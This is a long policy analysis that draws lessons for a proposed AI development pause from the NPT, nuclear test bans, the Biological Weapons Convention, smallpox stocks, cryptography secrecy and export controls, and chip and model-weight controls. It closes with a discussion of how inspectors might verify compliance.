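The states that drafted the main nuclear agreements kept their weapons and went on improving them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) recognised five countries as nuclear-weapon states, a legal status that no other country can acquire. The test ban of 1963 stopped its first three members from testing in the air, but they then carried out about twice as many tests underground as they had carried out in total before the ban. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has the same rules for everyone, but it permits protective research, which the Soviet Union used as cover for an enormous weapons programme. Most countries have nevertheless kept to these agreements for decades. They would probably be less patient about AI because, unlike a warhead, a withheld model can run all day and help to build its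 successor.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes

Under Article IX of the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, though China had exploded its first device little more than two years before the cutoff. The treaty text published by the United Nations' disarmament office, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, contains no procedure for admitting a sixth nuclear-weapon state.

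All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state get them. The five may keep their warheads, build more and design better ones, and the treaty does not require them to admit inspectors. Each of the five can also veto an amendment, much as MIRI's draft would let the United States or China veto a change in the training limits.

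In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and on ending the arms race "at an early date". The article sets no deadline, and the treaty has no penalty for a nuclear power that fails to disarm.

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also promised other states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and release natural gas. The nuclear powers would provide the explosions cheaply, without charging for research and development, but keep control of the devices, much as an AI company sells a model's answers and keeps the weights. Sweden wanted an international body to provide the service, since private deals would let the nuclear powers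 favour their friends. The offer came to nothing because peaceful explosions had few uses that justified the fallout. But Sweden's worry applies to any pause in which the holders of the best models choose who may use them, as ENISA found when it lost its invitation to use Mythos Preview.

Non-nuclear states can also use a gap in safeguards. The treaty neither bans submarine reactors nor requires their inspection, because they are military but are not weapons. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel such a reactor. The state must notify the agency and agree on reporting, but the agency cannot veto the activity or demand classified details. Brazil and Australia plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australia is relying on American and British designs that use weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors could lose track of material that could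 also be used in a bomb. An exemption for defence work in an AI pause could similarly prevent inspectors from monitoring military data centres.

### India's objection

India refused to join the NPT. Its diplomats called the treaty's terms on peaceful nuclear explosions "atomic apartheid", according to *NPT@50*, an archival study from the Indian defence research institute IDSA. A top-secret memo from April 1968, *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, lists the government's public objections. India objected that the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no purposeful link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and imposed inspections only on countries without the bomb.

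All four complaints had some basis in the text, but Husain did not believe in them equally. He told his government that its position on the nuclear powers' growing arsenals was "purely tactical" and carried little conviction, since most countries understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons to new states. He found the demand for faster disarmament more convincing. He was sceptical of British and American offers to open their civilian plants to inspectors, subject to national security, because a government could hide anything "under the guise of a weapons program".

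IDSA concludes that India had decided to stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the final draft appeared, largely to keep open the option of building a bomb. China had tested a bomb in 1964, before the treaty's cut-off for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, but India had not. Senior officials told the Indian delegation to vote for stronger disarmament clauses but to explain that these did not go far enough. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, by 95 votes to 4, India was among the 21 countries that abstained. It exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended India's 1998 tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998).

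India was right that the treaty discriminated, whatever its motives for complaining. A government that wanted the bomb for its own reasons could therefore refuse to sign and present its refusal as a matter of principle. Negotiators of an AI pause should expect the same from any country or company that wants to keep training. If the pausers keep models that others may not build, opportunists will have a good argument that also persuades people acting in good faith.

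### Near-universal membership and slow disarmament

The strongest evidence against India's position is that almost every other country joined the treaty, which has 191 parties according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but Finke notes that the UN does not recognise it as legitimate. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them in the 1970s.

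The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason most states have no nuclear weapons. Many governments had no use for a bomb, and others relied on an ally's. Countries that signed also got some assurance that their neighbours would stay non-nuclear, and easier access to civilian nuclear technology. Near-universal membership shows that states will accept an unequal rule when they get enough from it, but not that they think the rule is fair or that all of them obey it. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

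The non-nuclear states also gave up some of their bargaining power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1968 Burma wanted states to be able to withdraw if the nuclear powers failed to disarm, and Spain proposed limiting the treaty to 20 years. The final text instead called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Since then, the nuclear powers have been able to fall short of their disarmament obligations under Article VI without risking the treaty's expiry.

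The states that kept nuclear weapons have partly disarmed. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has around 12,000 now. But most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of which, New START, has expired.

At the NPT review conference in May 2026, the first draft of the closing document included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, but the final draft left it out. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, although the United States, Russia and China spent much of the conference accusing one another. If the United States and China led an AI council, they could similarly work together to protect their privileged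 access to withheld systems, even if they agreed on little else.

The members failed to agree on any document, for the third conference in a row. The immediate obstacle was a sentence about Iran, so slow disarmament was not the only cause, and perhaps not the main one. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to both the Iran war and the nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks. Nearly all the other states have kept their side of the bargain so far, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that it was wrong to assume those states would do so regardless.

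In July 2017, 122 non-nuclear states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from developing, testing, possessing or using nuclear weapons. Supporters hoped to stigmatise the weapons and put pressure on the states that own them. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty mostly binds countries that had already given up the bomb under the NPT. The 2023 draft AI treaty bans possession of the strongest models, and it would have the same weakness if the countries that hold those models stayed out.

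### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union said it would stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did too. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defence research organisation CNA, describes "many hurried tests" in the seven months before the moratorium began. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* counts 116 explosions in 1958, compared with 55 the year before. An AI developer that expected a training cap would have the same reason to hurry its training runs.

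The moratorium was voluntary, and nobody had defined how small an explosion could be and still count as a test. The lack of a definition became important in June 1959, when two designers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, warned that some bombs in the stockpile might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosive at a single point. The military halted production of some weapons and restricted how its crews handled them.

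*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a Los Alamos report, describes how the laboratory's scientists then proposed detonating bomb assemblies that contained too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion. They would start with almost none and add a little each time, until they could measure the beginning of a chain reaction and calculate how the full weapon would behave. President Eisenhower approved the plan, and officials ruled that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". They prepared a public announcement in case they needed one, but did not issue it. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments, starting in January 1960, and a second laboratory carried out fewer in Nevada. The most powerful one at Los Alamos released nuclear energy equal to the energy of four-tenths of a pound of high explosive.

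The laboratory identified a safer version of one bomb, and the military modified its stock. When an American bomber later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the explosive in one of its bombs detonated without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely without the modification.

The experiments also helped the United States prepare to test again. Much of the laboratory's testing staff had moved to other work within a year, and the programme restored some of the lost capability. In 1959 President Eisenhower's officials had promised him that no experiment would exceed one pound. In August 1961 President Kennedy approved raising the limit on laboratory experiments to one ton, according to the State Department's *August 1961*, a list of declassified documents. An exemption for safety work in an AI pause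 could easily grow in the same way if the laboratory that benefits, or its government, decides what counts as safety work.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and carried out 59 tests before the end of the year, while the United States carried out ten. In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), American intelligence analysts thought that Soviet generals wanted to develop missile defences and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to intimidate the West over Berlin. They judged that the Soviets had been preparing their test sites for many months during the moratorium.

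CNA attributes the troubles of the test-ban talks to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other. The American experiments at Los Alamos probably did not cause the collapse, since hardly anyone outside the laboratory knew about them until the 1970s, and Eisenhower had openly said that weapons research would continue. An agreement can therefore fail even when private use of a capability is secret or permitted.

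### Banning tests in the air but not underground

Eisenhower and Kennedy wanted to end all nuclear testing but could not agree with the Soviets on how to verify a ban. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, this disagreement eventually led to a narrower treaty. The Archive also notes that the American weapons laboratories and military chiefs saw testing as a way to stay ahead. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests lawful.

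The totals below come from adding up Fedchenko's yearly figures, which include the two bombs dropped on Japan.

| Country | Explosions, 1945–63 | Explosions, 1964–2017 | Of the later ones, in the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 349 | 683 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 | 0 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 | 0 |
| France | 9 | 201 | 46 |
| China | 0 | 45 | 23 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 11 | 0 |
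| All | 602 | 1,456 | 69 |

The three original members obeyed the treaty. After 1963 they carried out 1,199 tests, all underground. France and China, which had not signed, conducted every later test in the atmosphere. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, the harm that had alarmed the public, but it did not stop the development of new weapons.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty let the nuclear powers keep testing underground, and they took another 33 years to agree on a ban that covered those tests. A ban on releasing AI models could have much the same result, since it would still allow internal development, and public pressure for a wider agreement might fade once the visible harm was gone.

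The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing on its own from August 1985 to February 1987, according to the notes to *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. The United States did not join the pause and carried out 14 tests in 1986.

### Laboratory work under the later bans

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatories, 179 of which have ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine required countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Yet only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century.

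The five nuclear-weapon states now share an understanding that the treaty prohibits any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Some of the secret experiments of 1960 and 1961 went slightly past that point, so a test that American officials once approved as lawful would now break the rule. The first moratorium had not included a definition, and settling one took decades.

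Weapons research continues below that limit. The American laboratories run computer simulations, fire powerful lasers at tiny targets, and blow up plutonium in amounts and arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Lewis and Stein (2025) observe in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department tests nuclear weapons all the time without nuclear explosions.

This work is worth most to the country with the most data from past explosions. The United States can check its simulations against more than a thousand tests, and China against 45. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) cites experts who said that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The ban limits both countries equally, but it protects the American lead, which gives the United States a selfish reason to keep it. An AI leader might support a cap on training for the same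 reason, which could make the agreement both more stable and less popular.

The permitted work also causes suspicion. This year the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. Monitoring data are inconclusive, and international inspectors cannot visit the site until the treaty is in force. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but none had taken place by September 2026. The Arms Control Association wants governments to agree on voluntary measures at the old test sites to show that they are complying. Civil society groups proposed such measures in 2005, and some governments called them premature.

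### Protective research on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention exempts no member from its ban, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes five nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, every member gives up biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. An exception for peaceful work is hard to avoid, since nobody can test an anthrax vaccine without growing anthrax. But it makes the legality of a laboratory's work depend on its purpose, and the convention has no inspectors to check. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

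The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositary governments, but it began a large expansion of its secret weapons programme at about the time the convention opened for signature. Much of the programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, ran through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later showed that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the site.

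Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who left, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were doing the same. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but it could not prove this to people who assumed that its protective research was a cover.

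American biodefence work later gave suspicious observers examples to cite. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed several secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, but had not filled it with a live agent. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from equipment on the open market and made harmless bacteria in it. Another Pentagon agency planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine. The government maintained that the projects were defensive because it needed to understand the threats it faced.

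The bomblet was the hardest project to defend, because the convention separately bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, with no exception for protective purposes. Officials could answer that they had designed their copy for study, but any government found with a biological bomb could say the same. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that members exchange to build confidence. Weeks earlier, it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly to protect secrets about its biodefence.

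The NSA's reported red-teaming with Mythos Preview is ambiguous in the same way.

### The last stocks of smallpox

The handling of smallpox virus stocks is a better model for a deliberate exemption. After vaccination campaigns eradicated the disease, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two sites. The World Health Organization (WHO) allows only these two to keep the live virus. One is in Atlanta, and the other is now Vector, a research centre in Siberia. A WHO committee must approve their research, which has included vaccines, diagnostic tests and antiviral drugs. WHO teams also inspect both laboratories regularly.

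This arrangement has most of what the AI proposals lack. It names the holders, limits what they may do, and gives outsiders a say in each project. It also guards against a real danger, since the last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, worked above a Birmingham laboratory that was studying the virus.

However, it has two serious weaknesses. Vector had been part of the Soviet weapons programme, so one of the two trusted custodians had worked on the virus for the purpose that the convention forbade. The exemption has also lasted past its deadline. In 1996 the WHO's member states recommended destroying the stocks by June 1999. They later postponed the date, and in 2002 allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for further research. The custodians could always name another useful experiment, and there was no automatic penalty for delay.

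Destroying stocks of a virus has also become less final. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. A government that destroyed its smallpox could probably make it again. A developer that deleted a model's weights would similarly still have the data, the code and the people who trained the model, though retraining it would take a large and visible amount of computing power.

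### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Stored nuclear weapons deter attack and give their owners influence, but they do not help design better warheads. Thorn and Westervelt judged that even the American experiments during the first moratorium could contribute "essentially nothing to the design of new boosted weapons", because the designers needed much larger explosions. A withheld AI model can do much more to help develop its successor. If METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is roughly right, a lab that keeps its model during a two-year pause gains far more than a nuclear power did from waiting two years.

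This makes a promise to share or disarm later worth less under an AI pause than under the NPT. A non-nuclear state that joined the NPT in 1970 could wait decades for the five nuclear states to act on Article VI. It resented the delay, but waiting did not make it much less secure each year. Under an AI pause that left internal use open, the excluded countries could fall further behind every month and lose the economic and military weight they would need to insist on the promise. A commitment to share access "at an early date" would therefore be worth very little to them. They would want access at the start, or a permission for private use that expired unless they voted to renew it. The expiry should be automatic, as the smallpox stocks show.

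AI also makes the bargain easier in one respect. A developer can let millions of people use a model without giving anyone the weights, whereas a nuclear power can share the benefits of a bomb only by spreading the bomb or promising to use it on somebody's behalf. The pausers could therefore offer excluded countries useful access from the first day, and perhaps avoid much of the resentment that the NPT caused. India's reaction to Article V suggests that they would have to offer this access as a right, since countries would be dependent on the owner if it could withdraw the service.

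Verifying an AI agreement is more like verifying a ban on pathogens than a limit on warheads, because model weights, like a virus, are easy to copy and hide, and permitted research looks like forbidden research from outside. The Soviet biological weapons programme is therefore a warning against any AI agreement that allows private use for "safety" or "defence" and relies on the user's word about the purpose. But running a frontier model at scale takes thousands of chips, which inspectors may be able to find and monitor, while a germ laboratory can fit in an ordinary building.

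The Soviet Union's sudden return to nuclear testing would also be easier to repeat with AI. The Soviets had to spend months preparing remote test sites, and the Americans needed time to respond because they had let their testing teams disperse. A lab that had kept using a withheld model could begin its next training run as soon as it had the chips. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so even a short head start from leaving the pause first could decide who was ahead. Each government would want its own labs to stay ready in case the other side left, and from outside that readiness would look the same as preparing to leave first.

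## What happened to classified research and export-controlled technology?

Governments and companies that withheld knowledge have usually been free to keep using it. Secrecy and export laws restrict disclosure and transfer, but they seldom limit how holders use their own technology. How much the holders gained varied widely. British government researchers invented the encryption that now protects online shopping years before anyone else, but made almost no use of it. IBM discovered a powerful way of breaking codes about 16 years before academics published it, and used that knowledge to design a cipher that banks relied on for decades.

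### Two secrets in cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key in advance. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in a classified paper that this was unnecessary, because a receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep secret the key that unlocks them. Cryptographers now call this public-key cryptography.

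Ellis had no practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The receiver picks two large prime numbers and publishes only their product, N. In Cocks's paper, as quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange, the sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, and sends the remainder after dividing by N. With the primes 5 and 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. Anyone who knows the primes can calculate the power that reverses this, which is 11 in this example. Raising 18 to the power 11 and taking the remainder again gives back 2. An eavesdropper would first have to split N into its primes, which no method then known could do in practice for very large numbers.

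In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method, which lets two people agree on a key over an open line. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the method based on primes, but Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* and the paper itself credit Cocks.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford presented the general idea publicly in June 1976 and published a working method that November. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* quotes an October 1976 NSA memo's conclusion that the technique was "a 'SECRET' no longer". Three researchers at MIT published the method based on primes in 1977. GCHQ kept its own part secret for nearly 28 years, including 21 after the idea became public. The secrecy ended in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

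GCHQ got very little from its lead in public-key cryptography. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that the technique was only "being considered for possible applications", and Schneier (1998) notes that the first military device to use it, a secure telephone, came in the mid-1980s. In *Front doors and strong locks* (2016), Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, blamed the high cost of computing at the time and admitted that the agency had not been keen to share with academics. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. In his own classified memo of the evening, which Bomgardner quotes, Ellis recorded only that he dodged the question.

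IBM made much better use of its secret. In the early 1970s its researchers designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for banks and government offices, with technical advice from the NSA. By 1974 they knew about differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. The secret key cancels out of the difference between the two messages as they enter each scrambling step, so the attacker can predict which differences are likely to come out. With enough pairs that fit the prediction, the attacker can work out parts of the key.

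The designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) arranged its internal tables so that the patterns exploited by differential cryptanalysis would be rare. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) reports that the attack therefore needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, far too many to be practical. Coppersmith, who was on the design team, writes that IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because publication would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. This is an insider's account, but outsiders had already worked out several of the design rules by studying the cipher.

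DES users were protected against an attack they didn't know about. Some ciphers designed elsewhere lacked that protection, and academics used related methods to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, in 1988 and 1990. It is not publicly known whether the NSA had been using the technique against foreign ciphers, but it would have had little reason to keep the technique secret if it never expected to use it that way.

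| Knowledge | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | Almost six and a half years |
| Encryption based on prime numbers | November 1973 | 1977 | More than three years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | November 1976 | Less than three years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years |

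Because IBM and the NSA would not explain the design of DES, many academics suspected that the agency had built in a hidden weakness. They were wrong, and a Senate inquiry cleared the agency in 1977. But a declassified NSA history describes the 56-bit key length as a compromise, reached while the agency was trying to limit how much a good public cipher would hurt its eavesdropping. The agency had therefore helped strengthen the cipher against a secret attack while keeping it weaker against the obvious one of trying every key. A lab that withholds a model and asks the public to trust its reasons should expect similar suspicion, even if those reasons are good.

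GCHQ's experience offers only limited reassurance about private leads, because its idea took too much computation to be practical on the computers of the day. A lab with a withheld model already has the chips to run it and an immediate use for it.

### Export limits on strong encryption

After 1976 the NSA looked for ways to keep cryptography from spreading. One employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society in July 1977 that researchers might need government approval to publish, because arms-export rules covered cryptography. The letter caused an outcry. The agency's lawyers then drafted a bill that would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, but it made no progress in Congress. Academics eventually agreed to a voluntary system in which a five-member board, with a minority from the NSA, reviewed papers before publication. The reviewers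 asked for very few changes.

Export controls lasted longer. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. American companies could sell strong encryption freely at home, but software for the foreign mass market generally had to use keys of 40 bits or less. Americans could use 128-bit keys in their web browsers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

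The restriction let American intelligence agencies read more foreign traffic while Americans kept the better product, but it worked badly. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to break a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, and in 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley did it in three and a half hours. Foreign customers could see that the export version was nearly worthless, and they could buy from someone else. The NSA's history cites a March 1994 study that counted some 1,952 encryption products developed and distributed in 33 countries. The rules also exempted printed books, so supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, exported its source code in that form, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages.

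American software companies complained about lost sales, and researchers argued in court that the export rules violated freedom of speech. In 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department. The department allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in less than three days. In January 2000 the department let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries after a single technical review.

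In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites and browsers, including American ones, still accepted the weak export-grade encryption keys, so an attacker could make them use one.

A competent programmer can implement a strong cipher from a published description, but training a copy of a withheld frontier model from its description still takes thousands of chips. A ban on exporting weights would therefore probably hold longer than the encryption rules did, unless a foreign developer with enough chips released a comparable model.

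### Secret patents and restricted data

The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep inventions secret, even those of private citizens. If someone applies for a patent and a defence agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor not to disclose the invention. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

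The agency may use the invention while it is kept secret. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* exempts federal officials acting within their authority from its prohibitions, and lets the inventor seek compensation for "the use of the invention by the Government". The inventor may also use the invention, but can hardly sell a product whose workings must stay secret.

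In November 1963, a company called Conductron received a secrecy order on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles. It made the tiles for the Air Force's F-111 aircraft, and later told the Air Force that they also had commercial uses. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order stayed in force until February 1975. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) describes the case and calls the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Since 1945, military reviewers had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders, but inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department, ten of which were denied.

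Most secrecy orders fall on inventions that the government paid for. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The Patent Office imposed 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before, and none were on private inventors. An AI lab could also easily avoid the law by keeping its training methods as trade secrets, since it would never file the patent application that would bring them to a defence agency's attention.

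Nuclear information has a stricter rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on designing nuclear weapons, producing material for them, and using such material to generate energy is "restricted data" from the moment someone thinks of it, no matter who owns it, unless the government has declassified it. Knezo (2003), in *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls*, explains that the law at first allowed access only for defence. In 1954 Congress let private companies use restricted data for commercial nuclear power if their staff could get security clearances, and the government later declassified most of the information needed for civilian reactors.

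The government rarely uses this power against private research. In June 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of SILEX, a laser uranium-enrichment process that an Australian company had developed and an American one had acquired. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called it the first such action in more than twenty years. The department feared that the process would make it easier to produce material for bombs. The owners did not object, and companies with cleared staff have continued to develop the process commercially.

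SILEX resembles what some AI employees have proposed for their strongest models. A small group of approved people keeps working on something the government considers too dangerous to publish, and may eventually sell what it produces. Unlike a lab that withholds a model, the Energy Department had to publicly announce its decision to classify the work, and under rules it adopted in 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary could make that decision.

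### The pause on virus experiments

The US government has also paused a line of research and exempted part of it. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and many scientists feared that such a virus might escape from a laboratory. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories that year, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded them.

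The pause halted 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, who then directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Over the next three years the NIH exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The head of the agency that funded a project could exempt it after finding it "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Some exemptions were easy to defend. For instance, researchers who wanted to test MERS treatments in mice first had to adapt the virus to infect mice properly.

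But almost half of the halted projects resumed before the pause ended, and the official who approved each exception ran the agency that had already chosen to fund the work. The NIH knew which virus projects to stop because it was funding them. A pause on AI research would lack that advantage because AI labs pay for their own experiments.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with reviews by a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services. The panel worked in private. In early 2019 the journal Science revealed that the panel had approved two H5N1 projects and that the government had not announced the decisions. The projects were led by the same scientists whose work had started the controversy.

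In May 2025 President Trump ordered a broader pause, which covers any infectious agent or toxin instead of three kinds of virus. It applies to experiments that could have serious consequences for society and have one of seven listed results, such as making a germ resistant to treatment. The order ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries that the government considers hostile or lax in supervising research, and suspended it elsewhere until the White House wrote a new policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

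The 2025 order also ended the funding agency's sole control over exceptions. Agencies must report them to the White House science office, which reviews them with the national security adviser. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, and they missed the deadline. It again put off dealing with work done without federal money, calling only for a strategy to be developed.

### Chips and model weights

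The largest current effort to withhold AI technology is the US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the department rewrote the limits to cover the A800.

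In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world and added model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted published weights and many transfers by companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The department therefore had never enforced a control on a model before its order against Anthropic in June 2026.

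The United States has also loosened its chip controls. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than any it could legally sell there before, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The offer excluded Nvidia's newest chips. The next month, the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case, with conditions that included testing in the United States and a limit on the number sold.

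None of these rules limited what an American company could do at home. Under the January 2025 rule, a lab in San Francisco could have trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, used it to design a successor and sold its answers to most foreign customers, as long as the weights stayed in the country. The chip controls likewise let American labs buy as many chips as they can afford, so unlike a mutual pause, they slow down only one side.

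In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department justified its controls on chip exports to China by pointing to China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. This is a serious concern that equal treatment would not address, since a chip sold to a Chinese company for a chatbot can also serve the army, and an American inspector has no way to check.

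China accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and in December 2022 it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The US government replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security. China has since restricted its own exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. Its accusation about American motives is hard to dismiss after Sullivan's speech, although China also withholds its own military technology and would be very unlikely to sell its best chips to the US military. This history would make it harder for the United States to persuade China to join a pause, particularly if American labs could keep running withheld models that they had trained on chips China was not allowed to buy.

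## Can inspectors verify how a withheld model is used?

Inspectors could probably verify that a known data centre is not carrying out a large training run. Verifying how a finished model is used is much harder, because permitted and forbidden work can use the same chips and model and produce very similar text. To learn the purpose of the work, an inspector has to read users' prompts or question the users. The owner of a withheld model has commercial or military reasons to refuse both.

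Two papers by MIRI researchers review possible verification methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on finding AI chips and ruling out large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on AI research. MIRI wants a halt to frontier development, so it has a reason to hope that verification works, but both papers acknowledge that many of the methods are not ready.

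### From the location of a chip to the purpose of its work

An inspector has to find out where the chips are, whether they are training or running a model, which model they are running, and what the work is for. Each is harder to check than the one before, because the evidence becomes less physical and the owner has more to hide.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, since only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure that none left. They could also confirm a chip's rough location remotely by measuring how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Neither method helps with chips that governments have lost track of, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

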